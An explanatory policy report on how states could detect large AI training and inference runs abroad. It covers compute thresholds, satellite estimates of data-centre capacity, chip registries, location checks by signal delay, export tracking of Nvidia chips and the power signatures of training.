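# Detecting large AI training and inference runs in other countries through monitored chips

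## What does it take to notice a large AI run in another country?

States that agree to limit or declare their largest AI projects would need a way to check one another's compliance. Most proposals start with the hardware, because the most capable AI systems come out of large clusters of specialised processors that few firms can make. A state that knew where a rival's processors were and what they were doing would have a fair picture of the rival's AI programme. Researchers have worked on this seriously only since about 2023, and no state yet monitors another's chips under an agreement between them.

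### Chips, compute, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of neural networks. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs are the usual example, and Google designs its own, the TPU. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, distinguishes AI chips from gaming graphics cards by how fast they exchange data with each other. That speed matters because one chip cannot hold or train a large model, so the operator has to wire hundreds or thousands into a cluster, where they constantly exchange intermediate results. A data centre is a building that houses one or more clusters.

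Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second.

A neural network consists mostly of adjustable numbers called weights, which are set during training. The model makes predictions about a batch of data (the forward pass), then the software calculates how much each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. A large run repeats this cycle thousands or millions of times. Inference uses only the forward pass, so the finished model produces outputs without changing its weights.

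A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word), and inference takes two. Training a model with a trillion weights on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP. Inference with the same model takes about 2×10^12 FLOP per token, so it would take about 50 trillion tokens to use as much compute as training did.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for tracking compute because the other things an AI project needs are either too common or too small. Electricity is used everywhere, so accounting for all of it would mean monitoring the whole economy, while stored data and algorithms take up very little space. High-end AI chips, by contrast, have a narrow use, and a large run needs thousands of them. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements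 About AI Development*, add that the chip supply chain involves few firms, which makes it easier to monitor.

Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and the relationship changes as algorithms improve. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a researcher at the evaluation group METR, speaking personally, who called this "directionally much better than just compute". But someone has to run the model to measure its perplexity, whereas chips have delivery records and power supplies that an outsider has at least some chance of finding.

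### A run of 10^26 FLOP

The H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a rated speed of just under 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs lose time while chips wait for data. About 40% of the rated speed is a reasonable yield, which leaves 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. A run of 10^26 FLOP then takes

10^26 ÷ (4×10^14) = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.

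A single H100 chip would need nearly 8,000 years to complete such a run, while a cluster of 100,000 would need 29 days. If the operator got only 30% of the chips' rated speed, the cluster would need 39 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double that, so the cluster draws around 140 megawatts, about as much as 115,000 American homes.

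The number of chips needed also depends on the type of chip. Nvidia's GB300, a current model, has about two and a half times the H100's rated speed in the same arithmetic. Some 40,000 of them could finish the run in the same 29 days, on perhaps 80 megawatts. The gap between generations is wider for inference, because serving many users depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates that one GB300 does the inference work of eight H200s (an H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory), according to the Russian-language news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a check on one real model, the GB300 reached about half the throughput that Epoch AI had calculated, so the ratio is rough. Still, the difference is large enough that an inspector cannot convert a count of chips into an amount of work without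 knowing which chips they are and what kind of work they do.

The largest training run on public record, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5×10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, well above the example. Epoch AI also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace has held, the largest runs of late 2026 exceed 10^27 FLOP. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, as RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) points out, so outsiders can only estimate it.

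Several laws already impose duties on AI developers based on training compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk" and puts extra duties on its developer. California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same figure. Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required companies to report runs above 10^26 FLOP to the US federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. These rules depend on developers adding up their own compute and reporting it truthfully, and none of them requires a measuring device on chips.

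| Size of run | H100 chip-days | On 100,000 H100s | On 100,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP (EU threshold) | 0.29 million | 3 days | 1 day |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 2.9 million | 29 days | 12 days |
| 5×10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, estimate) | 14.5 million | 145 days | 58 days |

A hundred thousand chips is a small share of the world's supply. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports an Epoch AI count of about 20 million AI chips in data centres worldwide in August 2026, so the example would use half of one percent of them for a month. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single site could complete more than 20 such runs each month. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so that site could have finished a run of 10^26 in under two weeks, and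 Lee expected the largest site's capacity to more than double by the end of 2026. In a country with many such sites, a forbidden run would be one of many jobs on machines that are already busy.

How much the run would stand out depends on the country. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The Chinese company Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A run that would use a small part of one American site might therefore need the whole of a Chinese one.

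### From a nuclear precedent to four tasks

The research on checking such runs borrows heavily from nuclear arms control. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect which one they were doing. Shavit saw the same difficulty in AI, where harmful and beneficial models train on the same hardware and differ in code and data that outsiders cannot see. Baker (2023) studied three types of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He concluded that the foreseeable problems in AI could be reduced to a level that arms control had managed, provided that states first developed secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owner's secrets.

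Shavit's 2023 paper set out a full design for monitoring training, but not inference. Chips would keep occasional records of their activity for inspectors to sample, developers would keep matching records of their training runs, and chip-producing countries would track sales so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. The paper treated the operator (the "prover" in most of these papers) as a "covert adversary" that may gain from breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still look compliant to the verifier.

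*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by whose cooperation each one needs. Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assumed that the cheater would be a well-resourced state. They recommended tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because operators are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites. Most of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of development, but they thought physical access by inspectors could often substitute for missing technology. MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version from 2026, repeats the main advice and adds that the market for specialised inference chips has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be bad at training models, but a determined state might still manage to train on them.

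Baker and colleagues, in a 2025 working paper from the research institute RAND, brought large-scale inference fully into scope and divided the whole problem into four tasks. In their scheme the operator first makes a confidential declaration of the clusters it owns and the work they do. The verifier then has to establish that:

- the declared work happened as declared. If an operator states that a cluster spent the spring training a particular model on particular data, the verifier needs evidence that this run produced that model;
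- the declared work obeys the rules. A truthful declaration can still describe a breach, as when an operator openly lists a deployment that lacks a required approval and hopes that nobody will notice;
- known data centres do no large-scale work beyond what the operator has declared;
- no hidden clusters exist, whether inside a known data centre, at a secret site or in pieces across many small ones.

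If all four statements are true, the operator has not used AI compute on a large scale in breach of the rules. An operator that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the verifier does worst, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four. A verifier that would catch 90% of violations under three of the tasks and 30% under the fourth would therefore catch such an operator about 30% of the time. Even extensive research on reading the activity of known chips would be of little use to a state that had no idea how many chips its rival had.

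Baker and colleagues admit one gap. An operator could do half of a forbidden run on undeclared time in a known data centre and the other half in a hidden cluster, staying under the limit in both places. They propose setting the limit for each task well below the limit in the agreement, for instance at half.

"Large-scale" here means thousands of high-end chips working for several months. By the figures above, 5,000 H100s running for three months deliver about 1.6×10^25 FLOP, a little over the European threshold. Baker and colleagues go no lower because that would mean inspecting much smaller clusters and eventually consumer hardware, and because verification methods that rely on sampling and estimates cannot easily distinguish a small violation from noise. They acknowledge that a dangerous model, once it exists, may not need thousands of chips to do harm, and that their definition leaves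 such cases out.

### Three situations that people confuse

News reports and policy papers use "monitoring chips" for arrangements that have little in common politically.

A state can monitor another without its consent, using what arms-control specialists call national technical means. Wasil and colleagues list five that could apply to AI: satellite and infrared imaging, informers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. These can reveal that a large facility exists, but much less about what it is computing. Wasil and colleagues think a good estimate of a site's energy use could be converted into an approximate number of FLOP, but they expect this measure to be too coarse to catch anything but large violations. A FLOP total also does not identify the model that used it.

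Alternatively, a state that supplies chips can make monitoring a condition of sale. The United States is close to doing this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the bill's March 2026 committee text, which would give the government one year to require that exported AI chips carry a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. Software that reports a chip's location would qualify, as would periodic audits at the buyer's site. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to". In early December 2026, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland, 2026) reported that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package, though it was not yet law. Under this kind of arrangement, the seller monitors the buyer, but not the reverse. The bill is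 concerned with where a chip is, and the quoted text has no provision for learning what it computes. The bill also doesn't cover chips that China makes for itself, such as the Huawei processors at Horinger.

Most of the research concerns reciprocal monitoring under an agreement. Each state is both operator and verifier, and accepts intrusion at home because it gets the same access abroad. Shavit's precedent is the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors check its missiles at random in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits. An agreement gives a verifier declarations to check and a right to enter buildings. It also raises the standard of proof, because the evidence has to convince a government that may distrust the chip, its maker and the state where it is located. The hardware could be much the same as in the export case. A chip that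 reports its location could serve either a seller's export controls or a treaty, depending on who receives the reports and whether both sides do.

No reciprocal agreement of this kind is in force. The United States and China have talked about AI several times but have not come close to one. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still described the Lima statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

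In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. Trump told reporters then that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). None of this limits anyone's compute or lets either side see the other's chips. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government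 has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

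## How would one state know where another state's AI chips are?

Without an agreement, a state has to locate a rival's AI chips from outside. This is not very hard for the largest sites. A modern AI data centre produces so much heat that most of its cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Anyone can buy such images from commercial firms. They cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

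### Sizing a data centre from above

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Images in which each pixel covers 50 centimetres usually show all three. At 30 centimetres an analyst can count the fans on each cooling unit, and the fans are what make an estimate possible. Epoch AI works out how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans, and then calculates:

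IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including its share of the server and network

IT power here means the electricity that goes to the computers themselves. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the method estimated about 210 megawatts of cooling from seven towers, and a permit for the site implied almost exactly the same figure. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure, though it had tuned the model partly on those cases. It expects four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When the analysts mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model returned 1.5 gigawatts, which was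 unrealistic for a building of that size.

American sites are the easy case because local governments there often publish permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) applies the same approach to the Chinese site in Inner Mongolia, where analysts had less paperwork to use. Builders began clearing the land in October 2023. By June 2025 the first building was complete, and images showed coloured smears on its cooling-tower fans. Satellite cameras record each colour at a slightly different moment, so only spinning fans leave these smears, and the analysts concluded that the building was running. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above its towers but none above a second building, which still had a crane over it. By May the second building had spinning fans and cars parked in front, and by August a third was running too. Epoch AI puts the three buildings at 170 megawatts of IT power and 81,000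 H100-equivalents, meaning that their chips have the combined speed of 81,000 H100s. If those chips worked as efficiently as H100s, they could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in about five weeks.

The analysts could see most of the evidence for the 170 megawatts, but they had to infer much more to reach the 81,000 figure because no outsider has seen the chips. Epoch AI assumed that the site uses two Huawei models, the Ascend 910B and 910C, based on company disclosures and chip availability. It also assumed that the racks were about 76% full, the reported figure for the surrounding district. If the same 170 megawatts powered Nvidia's GB300s, the site would be as fast as roughly 200,000 H100s.

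Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, two researchers on computing policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the type or number of chips in a building or the power they use. The Federation of American Scientists study accepts that no satellite can see a chip indoors, but argues that the images provide an independent check on construction and a basis for broad estimates of capacity. In its two case studies, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, company announcements did not match what was visible on the ground. Horinger suggests that Heim and Pilz were right about chips but too pessimistic about power.

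Even an exact count of the chips would not show what they were doing. An operator can use a building to train a model one month and serve users the next without changing its cooling towers. Thermal images do not help much. In December 2025 the satellite company SatVu (2025) released a heat image of a data centre in Rockdale, Texas, detailed enough to show which cooling systems and substations were active. The site draws about 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, and it mines bitcoin. An AI cluster using the same power would give off the same heat. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using a site either, because AI companies rent capacity from cloud firms under secret contracts.

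### Smaller sites, power lines and customs records

Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Some of the rest is in buildings that nobody has tried to hide, such as the standard Amazon data centre, which has no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Amazon's own AI chips. Much of the remainder is probably in smaller buildings, which are harder to recognise. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked at what size detection from outside stops working.

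| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment | Time to do 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, rare on so small a building | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 80 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10 megawatts or more if nobody has hidden them, and that detection gets much worse below that size. The evidence for this cut-off is thin, since it comes from one automated image classifier, which found every site above 10 megawatts in its test sample and missed the four below it. They acknowledge this and add that intelligence agencies may do better than open research. They also think a state might be able to hide a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents,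 although the larger size would be difficult. Sites too small to notice are somewhat less of a concern, because one such site would need years to complete a large run, as the last column of the table shows (calculated from the chip-days in the previous section). A cheating state would therefore have to join many of them together.

A state could also look for AI chips by their electricity use. AI clusters draw a high, steady load day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, paper mills and bitcoin mines also draw a steady load, and the US government has identified 137 bitcoin mining sites in the United States alone. The verifier would also need the rival's utilities to hand over their records. Power lines are easier to check because they are visible in satellite images. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*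 (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says it is unlikely that any large data centre currently runs on buried transmission lines. Electricity use is not a useful signal for small clusters. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 5,000 H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and doubt that anyone could detect such a load.

Trade records can locate chips only by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has a database that combines customs figures with domestic production to estimate how many AI chips each country has. The estimate for China is very uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Chinese data on AI clusters as a lower bound because they include only verified systems. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and capacity rented abroad to estimate a total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with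 a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That range is 3 million wide, which is equivalent to thirty 100,000-chip clusters, each able to do a 10^26 FLOP run in a month.

Company sales data narrow the search further. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced about 78% of the world's frontier AI compute to the companies that own it. They expect further work to trace much of the remainder, which would leave the equivalent of about a million H100s with no known owner. They treat that as a rough ceiling on the largest possible hidden cluster. The ceiling is too high to be very reassuring, but sales records can at least set a limit where satellites can't.

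Informers can reveal things that images and records don't, including what a site is for. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, guards and engineers, any of whom might talk. Smaller sites employ fewer people, so informers become less useful at about the same site size as images do. Baker and colleagues expect underwater or otherwise hidden sites to be hard to detect with outside methods if the staff also keep secrets well.

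### Registries and counts

Under an agreement, the verifier would start with a registry in which each operator listed its AI chips by serial number, owner and location, and updated the entry whenever a chip was sold or moved. Inspectors would then visit the declared sites to check that the chips were there. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that states could set up such a registry in less than a year, because it needs no new technology. The difficulty is political, since foreign inspectors would have to enter the buildings.

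Inspectors could detect missing chips by checking a random sample of serial numbers. If an operator has registered 100,000 chips at a site and secretly moved 5,000 elsewhere, each number picked has a 95% chance of belonging to a chip that is still there. The chance of finding all the chips in a sample of n is therefore about 0.95^n, which falls below 5% at 59 picks and below 1% at 90. If only 1,000 chips were missing, the inspector would need about 300 picks to have a 95% chance of noticing. An afternoon's work could thus expose a fairly small diversion, provided that the inspector chooses the numbers and the operator has no time to bring the chips back. Rehman argues that American export audits are likewise useless if the buyer knows when the auditors will arrive. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and controls at the exits to stop chips leaving between visits. Security cameras are already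 standard in data centres.

Inspectors who sample chips from a registry cannot find a chip that the operator never registered. For chips not yet made, they could solve this by starting the record at the factory. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate leading AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all of these chips and also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and only three companies make that memory. Inspectors at those few places could record each chip when it is made and follow it through testing and packaging to the data centre where it is installed. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to keep new chips under control. If it worked, a hidden cluster could only contain chips that existed before the agreement, plus any that were smuggled or made domestically outside the tracking system.

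Older chips are harder to locate, because millions were sold before anyone kept a central record. States would have to reconstruct the record from sellers' invoices, buyers' declarations and intelligence. Under the draft treaty, international inspectors would check samples of the sales data. Baker and colleagues would also use the records of firms that supply other specialised equipment for data centres. An operator might hide where its chips came from but still have bought its cooling equipment openly.

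It also matters who counts the chips. The United States and Singapore have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended his company's dealings with Megaspeed by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. A government that suspects the buyer has little reason to rely on the seller's count, and a rival state would have even less reason to do so.

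A state could instead inspect every data centre above a certain size, including those that had declared no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart argue against relying on this. When they wrote, more than 80% of data-centre power went to non-AI computing, and some data centres house classified government networks that no state would open to a rival. Tracking the chips avoids most of those inspections.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

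Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so several proposals would have each chip prove over the internet roughly where it is. The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light.

1. The verifier runs a server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, which the operator could not have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result at once.
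3. The server checks the signature, which shows that the reply came from the holder of that chip's key, and records how long the exchange took.
4. Half of that time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, is the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's signed reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the verifier sends a request, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. It may be much closer, because cable detours and the time taken to sign the reply add to the delay. An operator can also hold back a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Radio links carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious verifier would set the limit at 1,500 kilometres.

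This is often good enough for export control. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not reply to a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds by fibre, or 17 by radio. If a chip replied within 10 milliseconds, the seller would know it was not in Shenzhen. The method is much weaker near a border, since a chip in Hanoi and one a few hundred kilometres away in southern China would give similar delays. Using several servers helps, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

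A treaty would require more precise locations, because the verifier wants to know whether a chip is in the building where the operator declared it. A circle with a radius of 1,000 kilometres covers 3.1 million square kilometres, about a third of the area of China. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometres of uncertainty. To place a chip within 10 kilometres, a trusted server would have to receive the chip's reply within a tenth of a millisecond, which leaves almost no time for signing and requires the server to be very close to the chip. A rival that allowed this would already have agreed to foreign equipment near its data centres. Scher and Thiergart see an advantage in coarser location checks, which would let a state show that its chips were in the right region without revealing the exact sites.

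The method also works only for chips that are switched on and connected. A chip does not reply if it is in a warehouse, has failed, has been retired, or has been moved to a secret site with no outside connection, and the verifier cannot tell these cases apart without an inspection. If 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster were out of service on a given day, a thousand chips would be silent for legitimate reasons, and a thousand stolen chips would look the same to the verifier. A rule that silent chips count as missing until an inspector has seen them would put the burden on the operator, but it would require many more visits.

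The signature shows only that whoever replied holds the chip's key, and a state that has the chip in its own laboratory may be able to extract that key. It could then put the key in another device at the declared site, which would answer correctly while the real chip was used elsewhere. Nvidia's H100 has a suitable key, but Scher and Thiergart considered existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states. They estimated in late 2024 that chips with better protection would take at least two years to develop. A separate security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, fitted to existing chips, might take one or two years to develop and another year to produce in quantity. Inspectors would have to find the chips before they could fit it.

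### Tracking for export control in late 2026

Chip tracking has become a commercial product. In December 2025, Nvidia introduced software for data-centre operators that is now called Fleet Intelligence. The customer installs a program on its servers, which sends readings to a cloud service run by Nvidia. According to Tom's Hardware, the service estimates each chip's location from those readings and from network delays. *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, by Jacobs, reports that the software also records power draw, utilisation and memory traffic, and that it cannot switch a chip off. The tool was optional at launch, and Jacobs thought it unlikely to stop smuggling because a smuggler could decline to use it.

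That changed in part on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covered more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs by then. That is about as many as the single example cluster in the previous section has. The software is meant to let Nvidia verify the identity and location of chips during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Nvidia will also physically check chips after delivery.

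TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software works on three generations of chips, but only the two newer ones, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, support cryptographic attestation, the signed proof that a chip is genuine and correctly configured. The older generation, Hopper, which includes the H100, does not. Nvidia has not said when the requirement will take effect or how it will verify locations during audits. An American company receives the data, so a rival state could not treat the system as neutral, and China has objected to chip tracking in general. The readings on power and memory traffic can indicate something about what a chip is doing, but Nvidia collects them for maintenance, and the new requirement concerns only what the chips are and where they are.

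The Chip Security Act would legally require tracking of exported chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do the tracking, but never put this in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment. The company already sells software that estimates location from network delay, so the industry's doubts about finding a chip's rough location are hard to credit, though doubts are more reasonable if the mechanism has to resist a determined state.

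Whether the bill becomes law now depends on the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century, as Eastland notes. The law might bring less technology into use than its supporters expect. Rehman points out that the committee's text lets the Commerce Department choose among the permitted mechanisms, so the department could choose audits alone.

Both measures miss a company's use of chips in another country, which doesn't require importing any. ChinaTalk counts capacity rented through the cloud as one of the two largest parts of China's compute. Even a perfect map of chip locations would show only where the rented chips are, such as Malaysia, and not who was using them.

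The Commerce Department addressed this with a rule on remote access that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence if they know that their chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 15,800 units, so the limit corresponds to about 760 H100s. That many chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 FLOP and about a year for one of 10^25.

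Linked data centres count as one, so a customer cannot stay under the limit by renting a little at each of several connected sites. The rule also covers remote access used to train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence. US-headquartered recipients are exempt but must report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). This would give outsiders a partial registry for one of the busiest transit countries.

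The rule depends on paperwork. Suppliers must ask data centres who their customers are and who owns those customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. The customer's nationality and the amount of computing power on offer trigger the licence requirement. The remote-access limit would not apply to an American company that rented a hundred times as many chips at the same data centre and trained a model of any size for its own use.

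## What traces do training and inference leave?

A chip's power draw depends on what it is computing. It draws the most power when its arithmetic units are busy, less when it is mainly fetching data from memory, and even less when it is waiting for other chips. Training and inference go through these states in different orders and proportions, so each has a signature, a pattern that an instrument can measure.

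### One training step

A large run usually uses many copies of the model, each spread over a group of chips and working on different data. All the copies go through the same four phases.

1. **Forward pass.** Each layer of the network multiplies its inputs by its weights. The arithmetic units are busy and power is high.
2. **Backward pass.** The chips work back through the layers to find each weight's gradient, the direction and amount by which it should change. Power stays high, and this phase lasts about twice as long.
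3. **Exchange of gradients.** The copies have seen different data, so their gradients differ. The chips average them over the network so that all the copies stay identical. Much of the arithmetic hardware has nothing to do, and power falls.
4. **Weight update.** Each chip adjusts its share of the weights, which takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading and writing.

The backward pass takes longer because it needs two matrix multiplications where the forward pass needs one. If a layer has inputs X and weights W, the forward pass calculates Y = XW. The backward pass starts from G, the gradient of the error with respect to Y, and calculates both GWᵀ, which the layer below needs, and XᵀG, the gradient for the weights. Each of the three products takes about 2 FLOP per weight per token. Together they make up the six FLOP in the rule of thumb for training, while inference takes two because it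 runs only the forward pass.

Power readings show this difference. In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured power every tenth of a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs (further training of a finished model) on small groups of GPUs. The forward pass appeared as a short interval of high power and the backward pass as a longer, more uneven one.

The weight update looks different because memory speed limits it. An H100 can do about 295 FLOP in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory (989 trillion FLOP per second divided by 3.35 trillion bytes per second). Adam, the most common update method, keeps two running averages for every weight, so the chip has to read and write several numbers to update a single weight. It does roughly one FLOP per byte moved, which leaves the arithmetic units nearly idle.

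In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second. The weight update in each training step appeared as a brief, deep dip in power, which distinguished training from inference more clearly than any other part of the step. They expected memory speed to be the cause of the dip but did not test this separately.

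Training also pauses periodically to save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can restart after a failure. Wang and colleagues saw power fall nearly to the level of an idle chip at each save. *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025) also reports steady power while training new models, with a quick drop at each checkpoint.

### Thousands of chips in step

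The pattern of training steps is faint in a single chip's power use. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the steps changed the power of one busy A100, an older Nvidia chip, by only a few watts in about 370. A chip training alone never pauses to exchange gradients with other chips, and the dip during the update was probably too short for the chip's own power sensor to detect. Wang and colleagues warn that these sensors measure only part of the time and cannot follow changes faster than a tenth of a second. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe could follow such changes.

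In a cluster, no copy can start the next step until the exchange is complete, so all the chips slow down together. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses published measurements to model the effect on the electricity grid. In its model, the cycle of computing and exchange repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange.

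Such a drop is easy to see at the scale of a cluster because the chips' changes add up. If 100,000 H100s each drop by 210 watts (30% of 700) at the same moment, the cluster's power falls by 21 megawatts. If the same chips varied by 210 watts at unrelated times, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically vary by about 66 kilowatts (210 × √100,000 watts), roughly 300 times less.

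The 30% figure is uncertain. *EasyRider* (2026) puts the drop at about 80% for an H100, so a job on 50,000 GPUs would swing between 35 and 7 megawatts. The estimates may differ partly because runs vary in how much of the exchange overlaps with computing. The backward pass finishes the gradients of the last layers first, and the chips can send those while they calculate the rest. Only the part of the exchange that remains after the calculation causes a pause, and a well-tuned run has less of it.

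Measured power swings repeat at intervals ranging from one second to tens of seconds, according to *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026). The interval depends partly on how much data the operator puts into each training step. A hundred thousand H100s training a model with a trillion weights process about 6.7 million tokens a second, so a batch of that size takes one second and a batch of 60 million takes nine. Power can also ripple 5 to 30 times a second within the high-power phase, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

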